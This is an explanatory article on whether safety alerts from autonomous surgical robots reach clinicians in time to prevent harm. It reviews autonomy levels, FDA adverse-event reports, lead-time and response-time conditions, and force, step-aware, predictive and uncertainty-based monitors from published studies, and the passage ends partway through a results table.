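# Can alerts to clinicians prevent harm from autonomous medical robots?

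## Autonomous medical robots and what a warning is meant to do

A medical robot is a computer-controlled machine that moves instruments in or around a patient. Most robots in operating rooms only reproduce a surgeon's hand movements. An autonomous medical robot carries out part of the treatment itself. Its software generates the movements while a clinician approves them, watches, or stands by to take over. Some robots also run a monitor, which is software that checks the robot against its operating constraints while it works. These constraints are limits the robot is meant to stay within, such as a region of the body, a maximum force or speed, or a minimum confidence in its plan. When a monitored quantity passes its limit (a constraint violation), the monitor can alert the clinician. Whether the alert prevents an injury depends on how early it comes and what the clinician does next.

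During a bowel operation, a robot arm might hold a loop of intestine taut while a surgeon supervises the arm and works beside it with another instrument. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in live pigs, in which a learned control program reached for the bowel, gripped it and stretched it next to an instrument held by a person. Most surgical robots give no sense of touch, as Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026) note in *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, so surgeons judge tension by eye. If the tissue shifts with the patient's breathing while the surgeon is looking at the cutting site, the pull may exceed its force limit and the monitor will sound a tone. The surgeon then has to hear the tone, connect it with the gripper and slacken the pull before the tissue tears. If the tissue tears after one second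 and the surgeon needs two, the alert does not prevent the injury, even though it was correct.

### Levels of autonomy

Yang and colleagues proposed the usual scale of autonomy for medical robots in 2017, and Jacobs (2026) briefly describes its six levels in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*. The latest count of devices by level comes from Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*. They screened 37,981 records from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale in the United States, and found 49 surgical robots that received a first or additional clearance between 2015 and 2023.

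| Level | Who does what | Example | Robots in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The clinician performs every function | Ordinary hand-held instruments | Outside the count |
| 1, robot assistance | The clinician keeps continuous control | da Vinci, which a surgeon steers from a console | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | The clinician hands over a specific task | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet along a treatment map | 4 |
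| 3, conditional autonomy | The clinician selects a strategy and the robot performs it | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes decisions under supervision | None | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no supervision | None | 0 |

The total is out of date because the FDA had also cleared systems from Medtronic and CMR by the end of 2025, according to *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems* (Alexander, 2025). But a January 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, still repeats the figure of 86% at Level 1.

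Other writers place the same machines elsewhere on the scale. Jacobs says surgery has reached Level 4. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery there, while *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* assigns most commercial systems to Level 0. The dispute is mostly about labels. In bone milling, the surgeon validates a plan, registers the patient's anatomy and then watches the robot cut. A person has chosen the strategy, as Level 3 requires, so Lee and colleagues' placement seems better. They also caution that the level is a poor guide to risk, which depends on the procedure.

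### What autonomous robots can do in late 2026

In patients, robots act autonomously only on narrow tasks that a clinician has approved in advance. The Level 3 robots in the count mill bone, position needles for prostate biopsy and harvest hair follicles. Soft tissue inside the abdomen moves, bleeds and varies from one person to the next, and surgeons still operate on it themselves. According to a May 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Urology*, cited by Nordqvist (2026) in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, autonomous soft-tissue surgery is at an early stage, and its advanced demonstrations have all been on animals or on tissue outside the body.

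The best-known of those demonstrations is SRT-H, a control system for the da Vinci robot. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the system on eight gallbladders outside the body, and it completed the clipping and cutting phase of gallbladder removal on all eight without human intervention. The phase has 17 steps, such as gripping the gallbladder and placing clips. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the system learned from about 17 hours of recordings of people performing these steps on tissue from 34 pigs. Every three seconds, a planning model receives the five latest camera frames and issues the next instruction in words, with a flag if the last movement needs correcting. A second model turns the instruction into about two seconds of motion. The planner was 97% accurate in predicting the next step, 95% in flagging whether a correction was needed, and 70% in choosing the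 right correction from 18 kinds. SRT-H was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon.

Eight successes in eight attempts are encouraging, but they are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 31% (the one-sided 95% bound). The conditions were also favorable. The robot paused for staff to load clips and change tools. *ImitateCholec*, a dataset for the same 17 tasks, excludes about 10% of specimens because their anatomy was abnormal, and people had dissected the rest before the recorded steps began. The correction flag resembles a monitor, but its output goes back into the robot's own planning rather than to a clinician. At one flag every three seconds, 95% accuracy would mean about one wrong flag a minute, though many of these would presumably be harmless.

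Work on live animals has gone further, but with very few animals. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) joined intestine in four pigs, with more consistent stitches than expert surgeons made. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a control program on 849 recordings of a surgeon's hand-held instruments. Under a surgeon's supervision, the program completed three of four appendix removals in live rabbits. The surgeon had to tell it which phase of the operation came next, because the software meant to recognise the phase failed with the endoscope in use. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes humanoid robots removing gallbladders from two live pigs, but they were not autonomous, since a senior surgeon steered them from a console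 throughout.

Robots that assist a surgeon, as in the bowel example, are at an even earlier stage. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of autonomous assistants and found that 62% used phantoms (artificial models of anatomy), 19% used simulation and 19% used tissue outside the body. About 70% of the assistants only guided the camera.

### What goes wrong with surgical robots now

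Surgeons steer most of the robots now in use, so the record of harm comes mainly from surgeon-controlled machines and is indirect evidence about autonomous ones. The largest early analysis, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016), used language-processing software to sort 10,624 reports that the FDA received between 2000 and 2013, when about 1.75 million robotic procedures were performed in the United States. The reports included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. The categories below overlap because one report can describe several malfunctions.

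| Malfunction | Reports | Share of all reports | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 14.7% | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 10.5% | 193 | 0 |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 10.1% | 52 | 2 |
| System errors | 536 | 5.0% | 23 | 1 |
| Loss or blurring of video | 275 | 2.6% | 18 | 0 |
| Other, such as damaged cables | 5,092 | 47.9% | 55 | 1 |

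A monitor that checks force and position would do little about a burnt tip cover. Unintended operation is closest to the bowel example because it includes movements the surgeon did not command or could not stop. Keenan and colleagues list a $700,000 settlement over one such case, in which a robotic arm moved spontaneously during a gallbladder removal and tore the patient's liver.

The system errors matter because they are alerts, which the robot's safety mechanisms raise when they find a fault the robot cannot recover from by itself. Surgical teams restarted the system in 43% of these events and switched to a non-robotic technique in 62%. Alemzadeh and colleagues describe one heart or chest operation in which an electronic component failed and the robot issued an error that no restart could clear. The surgeon carried on with the camera operated by hand instead of switching to a non-robotic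 technique. The procedure became very long, the carbon dioxide that held the body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured. The robot had detected the fault and alerted the team, but the problem was what people did afterwards, partly because of inadequate training.

These reports have serious limits. Manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must report certain events, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. Voluntary reports made up only 2% of the total, and manufacturers and distributors supplied the other 98%, so human error is probably under-represented. Many events never reach the database. The malfunction rate calculated from the reports is 0.46% of procedures, compared with an average of 3% in studies by individual hospitals. The yearly totals also cannot show a trend, because the manufacturer changed its reporting practices in 2012 and press attention brought in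 more reports the year after.

Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, repeated the analysis for January 2015 to June 2025. They found 66,651 reports in an estimated 15.9 million procedures, with 55.2 injuries and 3.1 deaths per 100,000 procedures. The earlier analysis found a combined rate of 83.4 injuries and deaths per 100,000 from 2007 on. The fall may be real, but the same reporting problems affect both figures. *Spine robots' hidden costs*, from Becker's Spine, summarises a study of spine robots in which precision problems made up 66.4% of reported complications and surgical teams abandoned the robot in 34.4% of cases.

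Surgical teams already receive alerts fairly often. Pham (2025), in *AUA 2025*, reports an analysis of 1,835,192 da Vinci procedures from 2022 in the manufacturer's database. The system produced at least one troubleshooting alert in 2.45% of them, some 45,000 operations. Teams aborted 0.07% of all procedures and converted 0.05%, so the great majority of operations with an alert went ahead on the robot. *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025), a pooled analysis of published studies, puts injuries from malfunctions at 0.01% of procedures. A rough comparison of the alert and injury rates suggests that alerts on these machines seldom precede harm, with a couple of hundred operations with an alert for every injury from a malfunction.

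### From violation to averted harm

After a robot violates a constraint, an alert prevents harm only if a series of steps succeeds. In the bowel example, the monitor must detect from a force reading that the pull has passed its limit, then sound the tone. The surgeon must notice the tone, understand that the gripper is pulling too hard, and release the tension in time. Any one of these steps can fail even when the others work. The sensor may read too low, or the surgeon may mistake the tone for the anaesthetic machine's, or may understand the problem but reach for the wrong control.

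The probability that a violation ends in averted harm is the product of six conditional probabilities, one for each step from one link in the chain to the next. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). A better detector can raise the total only to a limited extent, because the other steps can still fail. The product also slightly overstates the alert's benefit, which is the harm that people would not have averted without it. Some violations would never have led to harm, and in other cases the surgeon would have seen the tissue blanch and let go anyway.

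Time sets a further condition. Let *L* be the lead time, from the monitor's detection to the failure it warns of. Let *R* be the response time, from the alert to the clinician's first effective action, and *S* the time the robot then takes to stop or be corrected. An alert can prevent the failure only if

*L* ≥ *R* + *S*

Any delay between detection and the signal also reduces *L*. If detection comes after the failure, *L* is negative and no clinician can respond in time.

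*S* is easy to overlook because robot arms seem to stop at once. Yee and colleagues measured how their arm followed commands and found a pure delay of 85 milliseconds, followed by a gradual response with a time constant of 205 milliseconds. On those figures an arm told to halt needs about 0.7 seconds to lose 95% of its speed. At the controller's limit of 50 millimetres per second it would travel another 14.5 millimetres, which is a long way next to an artery. (An emergency brake may well be quicker; these are responses to ordinary commands.)

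To meet this condition, a designer can adjust the force at which the alert sounds. Suppose the pull on the bowel rises steadily at a rate *r*, the tissue tears at a force *F*, and the alert sounds at a lower force *f*. The lead time is then (*F* − *f*)/*r*, so *f* must be no greater than *F* − *r*(*R* + *S*). With invented numbers, if the tissue tears at 5 newtons, the pull grows by 1 newton per second, and the surgeon and arm together need 2.7 seconds, the alert must sound at 2.3 newtons or below. If harmless traction often reaches 2.3 newtons, the alert will sound throughout the operation. Response times also vary, so an alert set for the average response will come too late in a large share of cases.

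### Steering, approving and supervising

How long *R* lasts depends heavily on what the clinician was doing when the alert came. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission that divides the work of an autonomous medical system into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Clinicians can perform all four themselves or leave most of them to the system.

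A surgeon who steers the robot, as on the da Vinci, selects and executes every movement. This surgeon can respond to an alert by changing what they are already doing, without having to take over control first. However, Keenan and colleagues point out that surgeons at a console, away from the patient, may be slow to recognise bleeding or a perforation.

When a clinician approves each step, the software proposes steps and carries out the ones the clinician selects. An alert that arrives before approval is the easiest to use, because the robot is waiting and a slow answer only delays the procedure. In Yee and colleagues' system, the program could use electric current for cutting only if it requested the current twice in a row, with the instrument's jaws closed, the system armed and the operator's interlock released. Once an approved step is under way, though, the clinician is watching a moving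 machine and the time limit in the condition above applies.

A clinician who only supervises keeps just the task of monitoring and the right to intervene. The surgeon using TSolution One watches a screen and the cutting tool while the robot mills the bone. Axel Krieger, who worked on SRT-H, told Science Friday that the surgeon would have the same role in soft-tissue surgery, and could always stop the robot and finish by hand. An alert may be the supervisor's first sign of trouble. The supervisor must then work out what the robot was doing before a takeover, in which a human assumes control from the automated system. This is even harder for the surgeon in the bowel example, who is supervising one instrument while watching and operating another.

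## How a robot detects that an operating limit is being crossed

A monitor can't alert a clinician before it detects a problem, so the detection method limits how much warning the clinician gets. The simplest monitors compare a sensor reading with a fixed threshold. More complex ones change the threshold as the operation proceeds, predict when the reading will reach it, or estimate whether the robot's plan is likely to work. This complexity can make alerts earlier or more relevant, but it also gives a monitor more ways to fail.

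### Fixed limits on position, speed and force

A monitor with a fixed limit compares a sensor reading with a number that someone chose beforehand. To check position, the software calculates the instrument tip's location from the robot's joints, then tests whether the tip is inside the permitted region. *Toward Improving Safety in Neurosurgery with an Active Handheld Instrument* (Moccia, Foti and colleagues, 2018) describes robotic tools for brain surgery that keep out of forbidden regions. The software can calculate speed from successive positions, but measuring force usually requires a sensor on the instrument. The output is a yes or no, which the software can update many times a second.

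Retinal surgery shows how a force limit works. The surgeon passes thin instruments through small holes in the sclera, the white wall of the eye, and an instrument can injure the sclera by pressing on the edge of its hole. Engineers at Johns Hopkins University built the Steady-Hand Eye Robot, which holds the instrument alongside the surgeon and filters out hand tremor. Because a person guides this robot, it provides only indirect evidence about autonomous ones. Touch is a poor substitute for a sensor in this surgery because most surgeons cannot feel the forces at the instrument's tip when they peel a membrane from the retina, according to *Haptic Shared Control Framework with Interaction Force Constraint*.

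He, Patel and colleagues (2019), in *Preliminary study of an RNN-based active interventional robotic system*, used an instrument with nine optical sensors along its shaft. Each sensor reflects one wavelength of light, which shifts when the shaft bends. From these shifts the software calculates the bending moments *M*₁ and *M*₂ at two points a known distance *d* apart, and then the sideways force on the eye wall:

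*F* = (*M*₂ − *M*₁)/*d*

In calibration, the typical error was 3.8 millinewtons (mN, thousandths of a newton). He and colleagues set the limit at 60 mN in each of two perpendicular directions. A push of just under 60 mN in each direction at once would not exceed the limit, although the total force would be about 85 mN.

Choosing the limit is harder than measuring the force. *Bimanual Manipulation of Steady Hand Eye Robots with Adaptive Sclera Force Control* (Esfandiari, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2024) used the same family of robots but took 120 mN as the upper end of the safe range. Both papers take their limits from earlier publications. *Robotic Retinal Surgery Impacts on Scleral Forces* (Urias, Patel and colleagues, 2020) reports the forces measured while moving an instrument inside the eyes of live rabbits. The mean was 115 mN by hand, with a standard deviation of 51 mN, and 118 mN with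 the robot's help. If individual readings by hand follow a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, about 46% of them exceed 120 mN and about 86% exceed 60 mN, so an alert at either limit would sound for much of an ordinary operation.

Forces were far lower when a robot moved the needle by itself. *Autonomous Needle Navigation in Retinal Microsurgery* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a mean force of about 12 mN on the eye wall in eyes taken from dead pigs. The force was this low because the planning software took the force limit into account when it chose each movement. The comparison with live rabbits' eyes is loose, but it suggests that a fixed limit may suit an autonomous robot better than a hand-guided one. If the robot normally works at a tenth of the limit, exceeding the limit clearly indicates that something has changed.

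A fixed limit can fail when a reading hovers near it, because sensor noise makes the alert flicker on and off. Esfandiari and colleagues avoid a similar problem in their force controller, which takes over when the force reaches a threshold and returns control only when the force has dropped to 75% of that threshold. A more serious failure occurs when the reading is wrong. Position limits depend on a map that ties the robot's coordinates to the patient's anatomy, and Esfandiari and colleagues warn that eye or head movement can make such a map inaccurate. Estimating distance from camera images avoids the fixed map but also introduces errors. *Advancements in robotic surgery for vitreoretinal diseases* describes software that estimates the distance between an endoscope and the retina with an error of about 0.5 millimetres. The retina is 0.1 to 0.3 millimetres thick, so the software could show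 a small gap when the endoscope was already touching it.

A robot that checks a measurement against a fixed limit can detect a violation only once it has happened, even with a perfect sensor. The time available to prevent an injury therefore comes entirely from the gap between the limit and the level that causes harm.

### Limits that change with the step

In the bowel example, a single force limit would have to cover several steps. To use invented numbers, a contact force of 0.5 newtons might mean that the arm has hit something while reaching for the bowel, but a steady pull of 2 newtons might be normal once the arm is holding the bowel taut. A limit just under 0.5 newtons would catch the collision but also set off the alert throughout the retraction. Raising the limit above 2 newtons would prevent those false alerts, but the monitor would then miss the collision. A limit between the two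 would miss the collision and still set off false alerts.

A monitor that adapts to each surgical step also needs the current step as an input. In an autonomous robot such as SRT-H, the planning software can supply it. If a surgeon is steering, other software has to recognise the step from video or instrument movements. The monitor then applies the limit for that step, or a model trained on that step.

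In *Runtime Detection of Executional Errors in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, Li, Hutchinson and Alemzadeh (2022) measured how much it helps an error monitor to know which surgical step is under way. They used recordings of eight surgeons suturing and passing needles on a bench-top model with a da Vinci robot. Their monitor uses a neural network rather than a numerical limit. The network compares a short stretch of instrument movement with recordings of normal movements, and the monitor flags an error, such as repeated attempts at a step, if most of the comparisons show a difference. The results were reported as F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors caught; a perfect score is 1. With the best design, networks trained on a single step scored between 0.87 and 0.95, depending on the step. Networks of the same design that ignored the step scored 0.87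 on suturing and 0.81 on needle passing.

The gain appeared only when each network learned from both tasks. When Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each step of each task, the scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.90, probably because there were too few examples. The suturing recordings included only 29 instances of reaching for the needle, and eight of those contained errors. If a designer divides an operation into finer steps, each monitor needs more recordings of mistakes, which are hard to collect.

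The scores also depend on the monitor always having the correct step, which it did because people had labelled the recordings by hand. In an operation, recognising the step takes time and is sometimes done wrongly, and Li and colleagues point out that a wrong step would activate the wrong monitor. In the bowel example, the retraction limit might apply while the arm was still reaching, so a collision at 0.5 newtons would raise no alert. Phase recognition did fail in Yee and colleagues' rabbit operations.

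### Predicting when the limit will be reached

A monitor can gain time by extrapolating. Suppose a reading *x* is rising at a rate *v* toward a limit *x*ₘₐₓ. If the rate stays constant, the reading after a time *t* will be *x* + *vt*. Setting this equal to the limit and solving for *t* gives the time to violation:

*T* = (*x*ₘₐₓ − *x*)/*v*

The time to violation, *T*, is the distance to the limit divided by the speed at which the reading is approaching it. The same formula applies to an instrument approaching an artery, with the distance in millimetres and the speed in millimetres per second. If the reading is steady or falling, the formula predicts no violation. The monitor raises an alert when *T* drops below a chosen value.

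If an instrument presses on the eye wall with 100 mN, the limit is 120 mN, and the force is rising by 40 mN per second, the time to violation is 20/40, or half a second. The lead time, which runs until the injury, may be slightly longer because the eye wall may withstand more than the limit. But half a second is less than the roughly 0.7 seconds that Yee and colleagues' arm would need to lose most of its speed.

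Sensor noise makes the estimate less reliable, mainly through the rate. The simplest way to find *v* is to take two readings a time Δ apart and divide their difference by Δ. If each reading has an independent error of typical size σ, the typical error in the rate is √2 σ/Δ. With He and colleagues' sensor error of 3.8 mN and readings a tenth of a second apart, this comes to about 54 mN per second, which is more than the rate itself. The monitor would often find a falling force when the force was rising. With readings half a second apart, the error shrinks to about 11 mN per second, and the estimated time to violation would typically lie between 0.4 and 0.7 seconds. (If the sensor's error is mostly a constant offset, it cancels in the subtraction and the rate is more accurate than this.)

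The longer interval creates a delay, though. Suppose the limit is 120 mN, the force has been steady at 100 mN and begins to rise by 40 mN per second, and the monitor should sound when *T* falls to half a second. If the monitor could measure the rate perfectly, it would sound at once. But a monitor that compares the current reading with one from half a second ago still includes some of the steady period. After a quarter of a second the force is 110 mN, and the monitor calculates a rate of only 20 mN per second. It therefore estimates *T* as 10/20, or half a second, and sounds the alert, but the true time to violation is 10/40, or a quarter of a second. Smoothing away the noise has halved the warning time, even before counting the time needed to compute the estimate and sound the tone.

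He and colleagues replaced the formula with a recurrent neural network, which processes readings in order and carries information from each one to the next. The network used the recent force on the eye wall, the depth of the instrument and the robot's velocity to assign one of four labels to the next 200 milliseconds: safe, or over the limit at some point in one direction, the other, or both. They trained it on 50 runs in which an engineer familiar with the robot traced colored lines inside a rubber eye. In principle, such a network can learn patterns that a straight line misses, such as a push that usually levels off as the instrument turns back.

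Doubling the prediction range from 100 to 200 milliseconds raised the share of unsafe cases the network missed only from 9% to 11%. A larger network missed 8% at 100 milliseconds but needed 26 milliseconds for each prediction instead of 10. Computing time shortens the warning, and He and colleagues chose the smaller network. The warning is at most 200 milliseconds, because the label "unsafe" covers every moment from the present to the end of the window, so a correct prediction may come just before the violation or during it. Predictions made during a violation are also the easiest to get right, which probably inflates the 89% success rate. One engineer's habits may also be a poor guide to how a surgeon's hand will move.

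A similar network in *Real Time Prediction of Sclera Force with LSTM Neural Networks* (2020) predicted the force 100 milliseconds ahead with 95.29% accuracy. However, a force that rises by 40 mN per second changes by only 4 mN in that time, about the size of He and colleagues' sensor error, so predicting no change would often be nearly as accurate. When the system turned its predictions into sounds for the user, the share of unsafe forces fell from 40.19% to 15.43%. People take more than 100 milliseconds to respond even to a sound they expect, so users are unlikely to have stopped each violation before it began. More likely, the sounds shortened the violations or taught users to press more gently.

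Sound alerts performed worse in *Toward Safe Retinal Microsurgery* (2020), in which 14 people, including four surgeons, did a tracing task in an artificial eye with three kinds of help. The share of unsafe instances was 38.4% when sounds indicated the force, 26.2% with force feedback, and about 2.5% when the robot used a network's predictions to move the instrument away by itself. The two results for sound differ so sharply that neither is a dependable estimate of how well such alerts work. But the low figure for automatic action makes sense, because a controller can act within a fraction of a second, which is rarely enough time for a person.

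### Monitoring the robot's own uncertainty

An autonomous robot can fail without any sudden change in force or position. It may grip the tissue in a bad place and then make gentle, useless movements. To catch such failures, a monitor can estimate the uncertainty in the control program's choice of next movement. Thompson, Koe and colleagues tested this method on a research version of the da Vinci robot, using pieces of chicken and beef (*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, 2025).

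The robot's task was to pull a piece of tissue into a target shape. A depth camera recorded the tissue as a cloud of points. A neural network used this cloud, a second cloud showing the target shape, and the point where the robot was holding the tissue to calculate how the gripper should move and turn. The network had learned only from 11,566 simulations of a soft box. When the grip was good and the target simple, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials. With a poor grip, an unfamiliar tissue shape, or a target that needed several kinds of movement in sequence, such as folding, it succeeded in one of 15 trials.

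Thompson and colleagues trained five copies of the network on the same data, starting each from different random values. The robot followed the average of their five answers. The monitor calculated the disagreement in position as the average squared distance between each network's answer and the mean:

*D* = (1/5) Σ |*p*ᵢ − *p̄*|²

Here *p*ᵢ is the movement from network *i*, and *p̄* is the mean of all five. A similar sum, using angles, gave the disagreement in rotation. They also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which needs only one network and runs it many times with random parts switched off. But this made the control program itself perform worse, and the robot failed in all ten trials.

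In 30 trials on chicken, the change in the networks' disagreement after the robot's first movement separated successful trials from failed ones much better than the level of disagreement, which was similar in both. Thompson and colleagues measured the separation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For position, the divergence was 0.357 for the level and 3.107 for the change. For rotation, it was 0.507 for the level and 4.078 for the change. Disagreement tended to drop more after the first movement in successful trials. A plausible explanation is that a good first movement brings the tissue closer to its target and leaves an easier problem, on which the networks agree. The level may depend partly on how large the required movement is.

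The thresholds came from the 30 trials. The robot requested help unless the disagreement fell by at least 0.310 for position, or 0.487 for rotation. When it did, a person took over and finished the task. The table shows the results of 20 new trials on chicken and 20 on beef, with the same thresholds for both. "Either" means the robot asked for help if it missed at least one threshold.

| Tissue and threshold | Help needed, requested | Help needed, not requested | Help not needed, requested | Help not needed, not requested |
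|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, position | 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Chicken, rotation | 9 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Chicken, either | 10 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Beef, position | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Beef, rotation | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Beef, either | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

The position threshold performed best overall. It caught 19 of the 21 failures and triggered 23 requests, of which 19 were necessary (83% precision). The rotation threshold also caught 19 failures but triggered eight unneeded requests instead of four. Sending a request when either threshold was crossed caught 20 failures but produced nine unneeded requests, each of which could distract a clinician from other work. Because the sample had only 21 failures, the position threshold's true miss rate could be as high as 27% (one-sided 95% bound).

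With requests based on position, the robot and the person together succeeded in 38 of 40 trials, or 95%. Without requests, the robot would have succeeded in 19, or 47.5%. A person finished 23 of the 38 successful trials and the robot finished 15 by itself, so the 95% measures the performance of the whole system. A robot that asked for help every time would have done at least as well, as long as the person always succeeded. The monitor was therefore useful because it let the robot finish 15 of the 19 tasks it could manage alone, while it detected most of the tasks the robot would have failed.

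The thresholds did not work equally well on a new task. In a two-armed version, a person steered the left arm while the networks controlled the right. The position threshold led to seven requests for help in ten trials, only one of them necessary. The rotation threshold, which had done worse with one arm, led to one request, which was necessary. All the trials succeeded, but so few needed help that they provide little evidence about missed failures.

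Thompson and colleagues did not test whether a person could take over in time to prevent harm. The robot handed over to someone already waiting at the controls, and the meat came to no harm during the handover. Their study shows that the monitor can often predict which attempts will fail, but *L* and *R* in the condition *L* ≥ *R* + *S* remain unknown. Encouragingly, the signal comes early in the task, after one movement, though in a patient that movement might already have pulled on the wrong tissue. Because the researchers set the thresholds using only the first change, the results reveal little about problems that begin later, such as a grip that slips halfway through.

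The networks can also agree and be wrong, because all five learned from the same simulations and receive the same image of the tissue. If the camera software outlines the wrong piece of tissue, the networks may agree on a movement suited to that piece.

### Harm that violates no constraint

Some injuries happen while every reading stays within its limit. During gallbladder removal, a surgeon or robot must clip and cut the small duct that drains the gallbladder. The main bile duct from the liver lies close by, and cutting it is a serious injury. If the robot's vision software misidentifies the main duct as the smaller one, the robot could clip and cut it while force, speed and position all stay within their limits, so the monitors of those readings would raise no alert.

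A registration error has the same effect. Before a robot mills bone, the surgeon registers the patient's anatomy so that the robot can match the plan to the actual bone. If the registration is off by 3 millimetres, the robot will cut 3 millimetres from the intended place. Its calculated position will still match the plan, so a monitor that relies on the same registration cannot detect the error.

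Correct movements can also cause harm when they are made in the wrong order. Li and colleagues distinguish executional errors, in which a step fails, from procedural errors, in which someone performs steps correctly but skips some or changes their order. Their monitor checks only for executional errors. A robot that cut a duct before placing all the clips would commit a procedural error, even if the cut itself were flawless. Duration can matter too. A pull that the bowel tolerates for a minute may cut off its blood supply over an hour.

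Designers can guard against some of these harms with constraints, such as forbidding any cut until the camera images confirm that the clips are in place, or limiting how long the robot may hold tissue under tension. Each constraint works only if someone has foreseen the harm and a sensor can detect it. Misidentified anatomy is harder to catch because the monitor often depends on the same images as the robot. Unusual anatomy may make a set of networks disagree, which would at least prompt a request for help. If they all identify the wrong duct, catching the mistake requires a check that draws on information the robot did not use, such as a second kind of imaging or a surgeon's own examination of the duct before approving the cut.

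## How much warning monitors gave in surgical robot experiments

Few experiments with surgical robots have measured lead time, the *L* in the condition above. Homa Alemzadeh, first author of the early analysis of FDA reports, has since measured it twice with colleagues at the University of Virginia. Their first monitor warned seconds before failures on average, but their second usually detected errors after they had happened. Newer detectors are more accurate, but they also tend to detect failures after they have begun.

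### Limits learned from ten runs

Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh (2019), in *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery*, used a Raven II, a research robot that a person steers from a console. To simulate debridement, the removal of dead tissue from a wound, the robot had to pick up a block, carry it to a receptacle and drop it in. Five people who had never used the console practised for 30 minutes and then produced ten runs without faults.

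The researchers divided the task into six subtasks, such as grabbing the block and moving up. For each subtask, the software set limits at the highest and lowest values that the instrument's position and the gripper's angle reached in the correct runs. In a later run, the monitor identified the current subtask from the robot's joint movements and applied that subtask's limits. This recognition was rough, as the predicted subtasks overlapped with the true ones by about 75%, and the timing of the move toward the block was off by an average of 76 frames, or about 2.5 seconds.

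To cause failures, the researchers replayed recorded runs and altered the data on its way to the robot's control software. Some changes made the instrument jump to a wrong position, and others forced the gripper to a random angle between 0.1 and 1.4 radians (about 6 to 80 degrees). A separate program timed the failures from video, which the monitor never used. It timed a dropped block by finding the moment when two neighbouring frames suddenly differed. If the robot never picked up the block or left it in the wrong place, the program compared the block's path with its path in a correct run.

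The results below compare limits set exactly at the recorded extremes with limits one standard deviation wider.

| Fault | Margin | Failures caught | False alarms in runs without a failure | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | None | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1.7 s |
| Sudden jump | One standard deviation | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | No alerts |
| Dropped block | None | 6 of 6 | 2 of 10 | 14.4 s |
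| Dropped block | One standard deviation | 6 of 6 | 1 of 10 | 11.4 s |

The monitor warned of dropped blocks well in advance because the gripper's angle could stay outside its limit for several subtasks before the block fell. A slightly wide grip still held the block, which fell only when the angle exceeded about 0.8 radians. The wider margin shortened the warning by three seconds and removed one false alarm, which seems a reasonable trade because 11.4 seconds of warning remained.

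With the same margin, the monitor missed every sudden jump that ended in a failure, because the instrument stayed within one standard deviation of its usual range. The movement itself probably made these jumps dangerous, since an instrument can hit an obstacle while travelling between two ordinary positions. A speed limit might have caught them, but this monitor checked only position and gripper angle.

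Limits without a margin are also likely to cause many false alarms in normal use. If a new run resembles the ten earlier ones, a given reading has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding its previous maximum and the same chance of falling below its previous minimum, so it will break a limit in up to 18% of faultless runs. The monitor checked three position coordinates and the gripper angle in each of six subtasks, which makes 24 pairs of limits. If the pairs were independent, about 99% of faultless runs would break at least one limit. The readings are related, so the true figure is lower, but it could still be high.

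The experiment did not measure how often the monitor gives false alarms in undisturbed operation, because every test run contained injected faults, including the runs that ended without a failure. The seven false alarms in ten therefore measure only how often a harmless fault set off the monitor.

### A classifier that was usually late

In *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020) replaced the limits with two stages of neural networks. The first network uses the instrument's movements to identify the current gesture, a short step such as pushing a needle through tissue. It then activates a second network, trained on that gesture, to classify the movement as safe or erroneous.

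The researchers tested the system on two tasks. For block transfer, two people made 20 correct runs in a simulator of the Raven II, and the researchers injected 651 faults that gradually changed the gripper's angle and the instrument's position. Of these faults, 498 led to a failure. The robot dropped the block too early in 392 cases and failed to release it in 106. For suturing, the researchers used 39 recordings of surgeons practising on a research version of the da Vinci, and looked for the surgeons' own mistakes in the videos. They marked 144 of 793 gestures as erroneous, for example because the surgeon needed several attempts or an instrument left the camera's view.

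On average, the monitor detected errors 1,693 milliseconds late in block transfer and 57 milliseconds late in suturing. The paper's abstract gives these figures as an average "reaction time window" without a minus sign, so they look like lead times. Yasar and Alemzadeh calculate reaction time by subtracting the time of detection from the time of the error, so a negative value means late detection. Both averages are negative in the full results.

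| Task | How the monitor knew the gesture | Average lead time | Spread | Errors detected early | F1 score |
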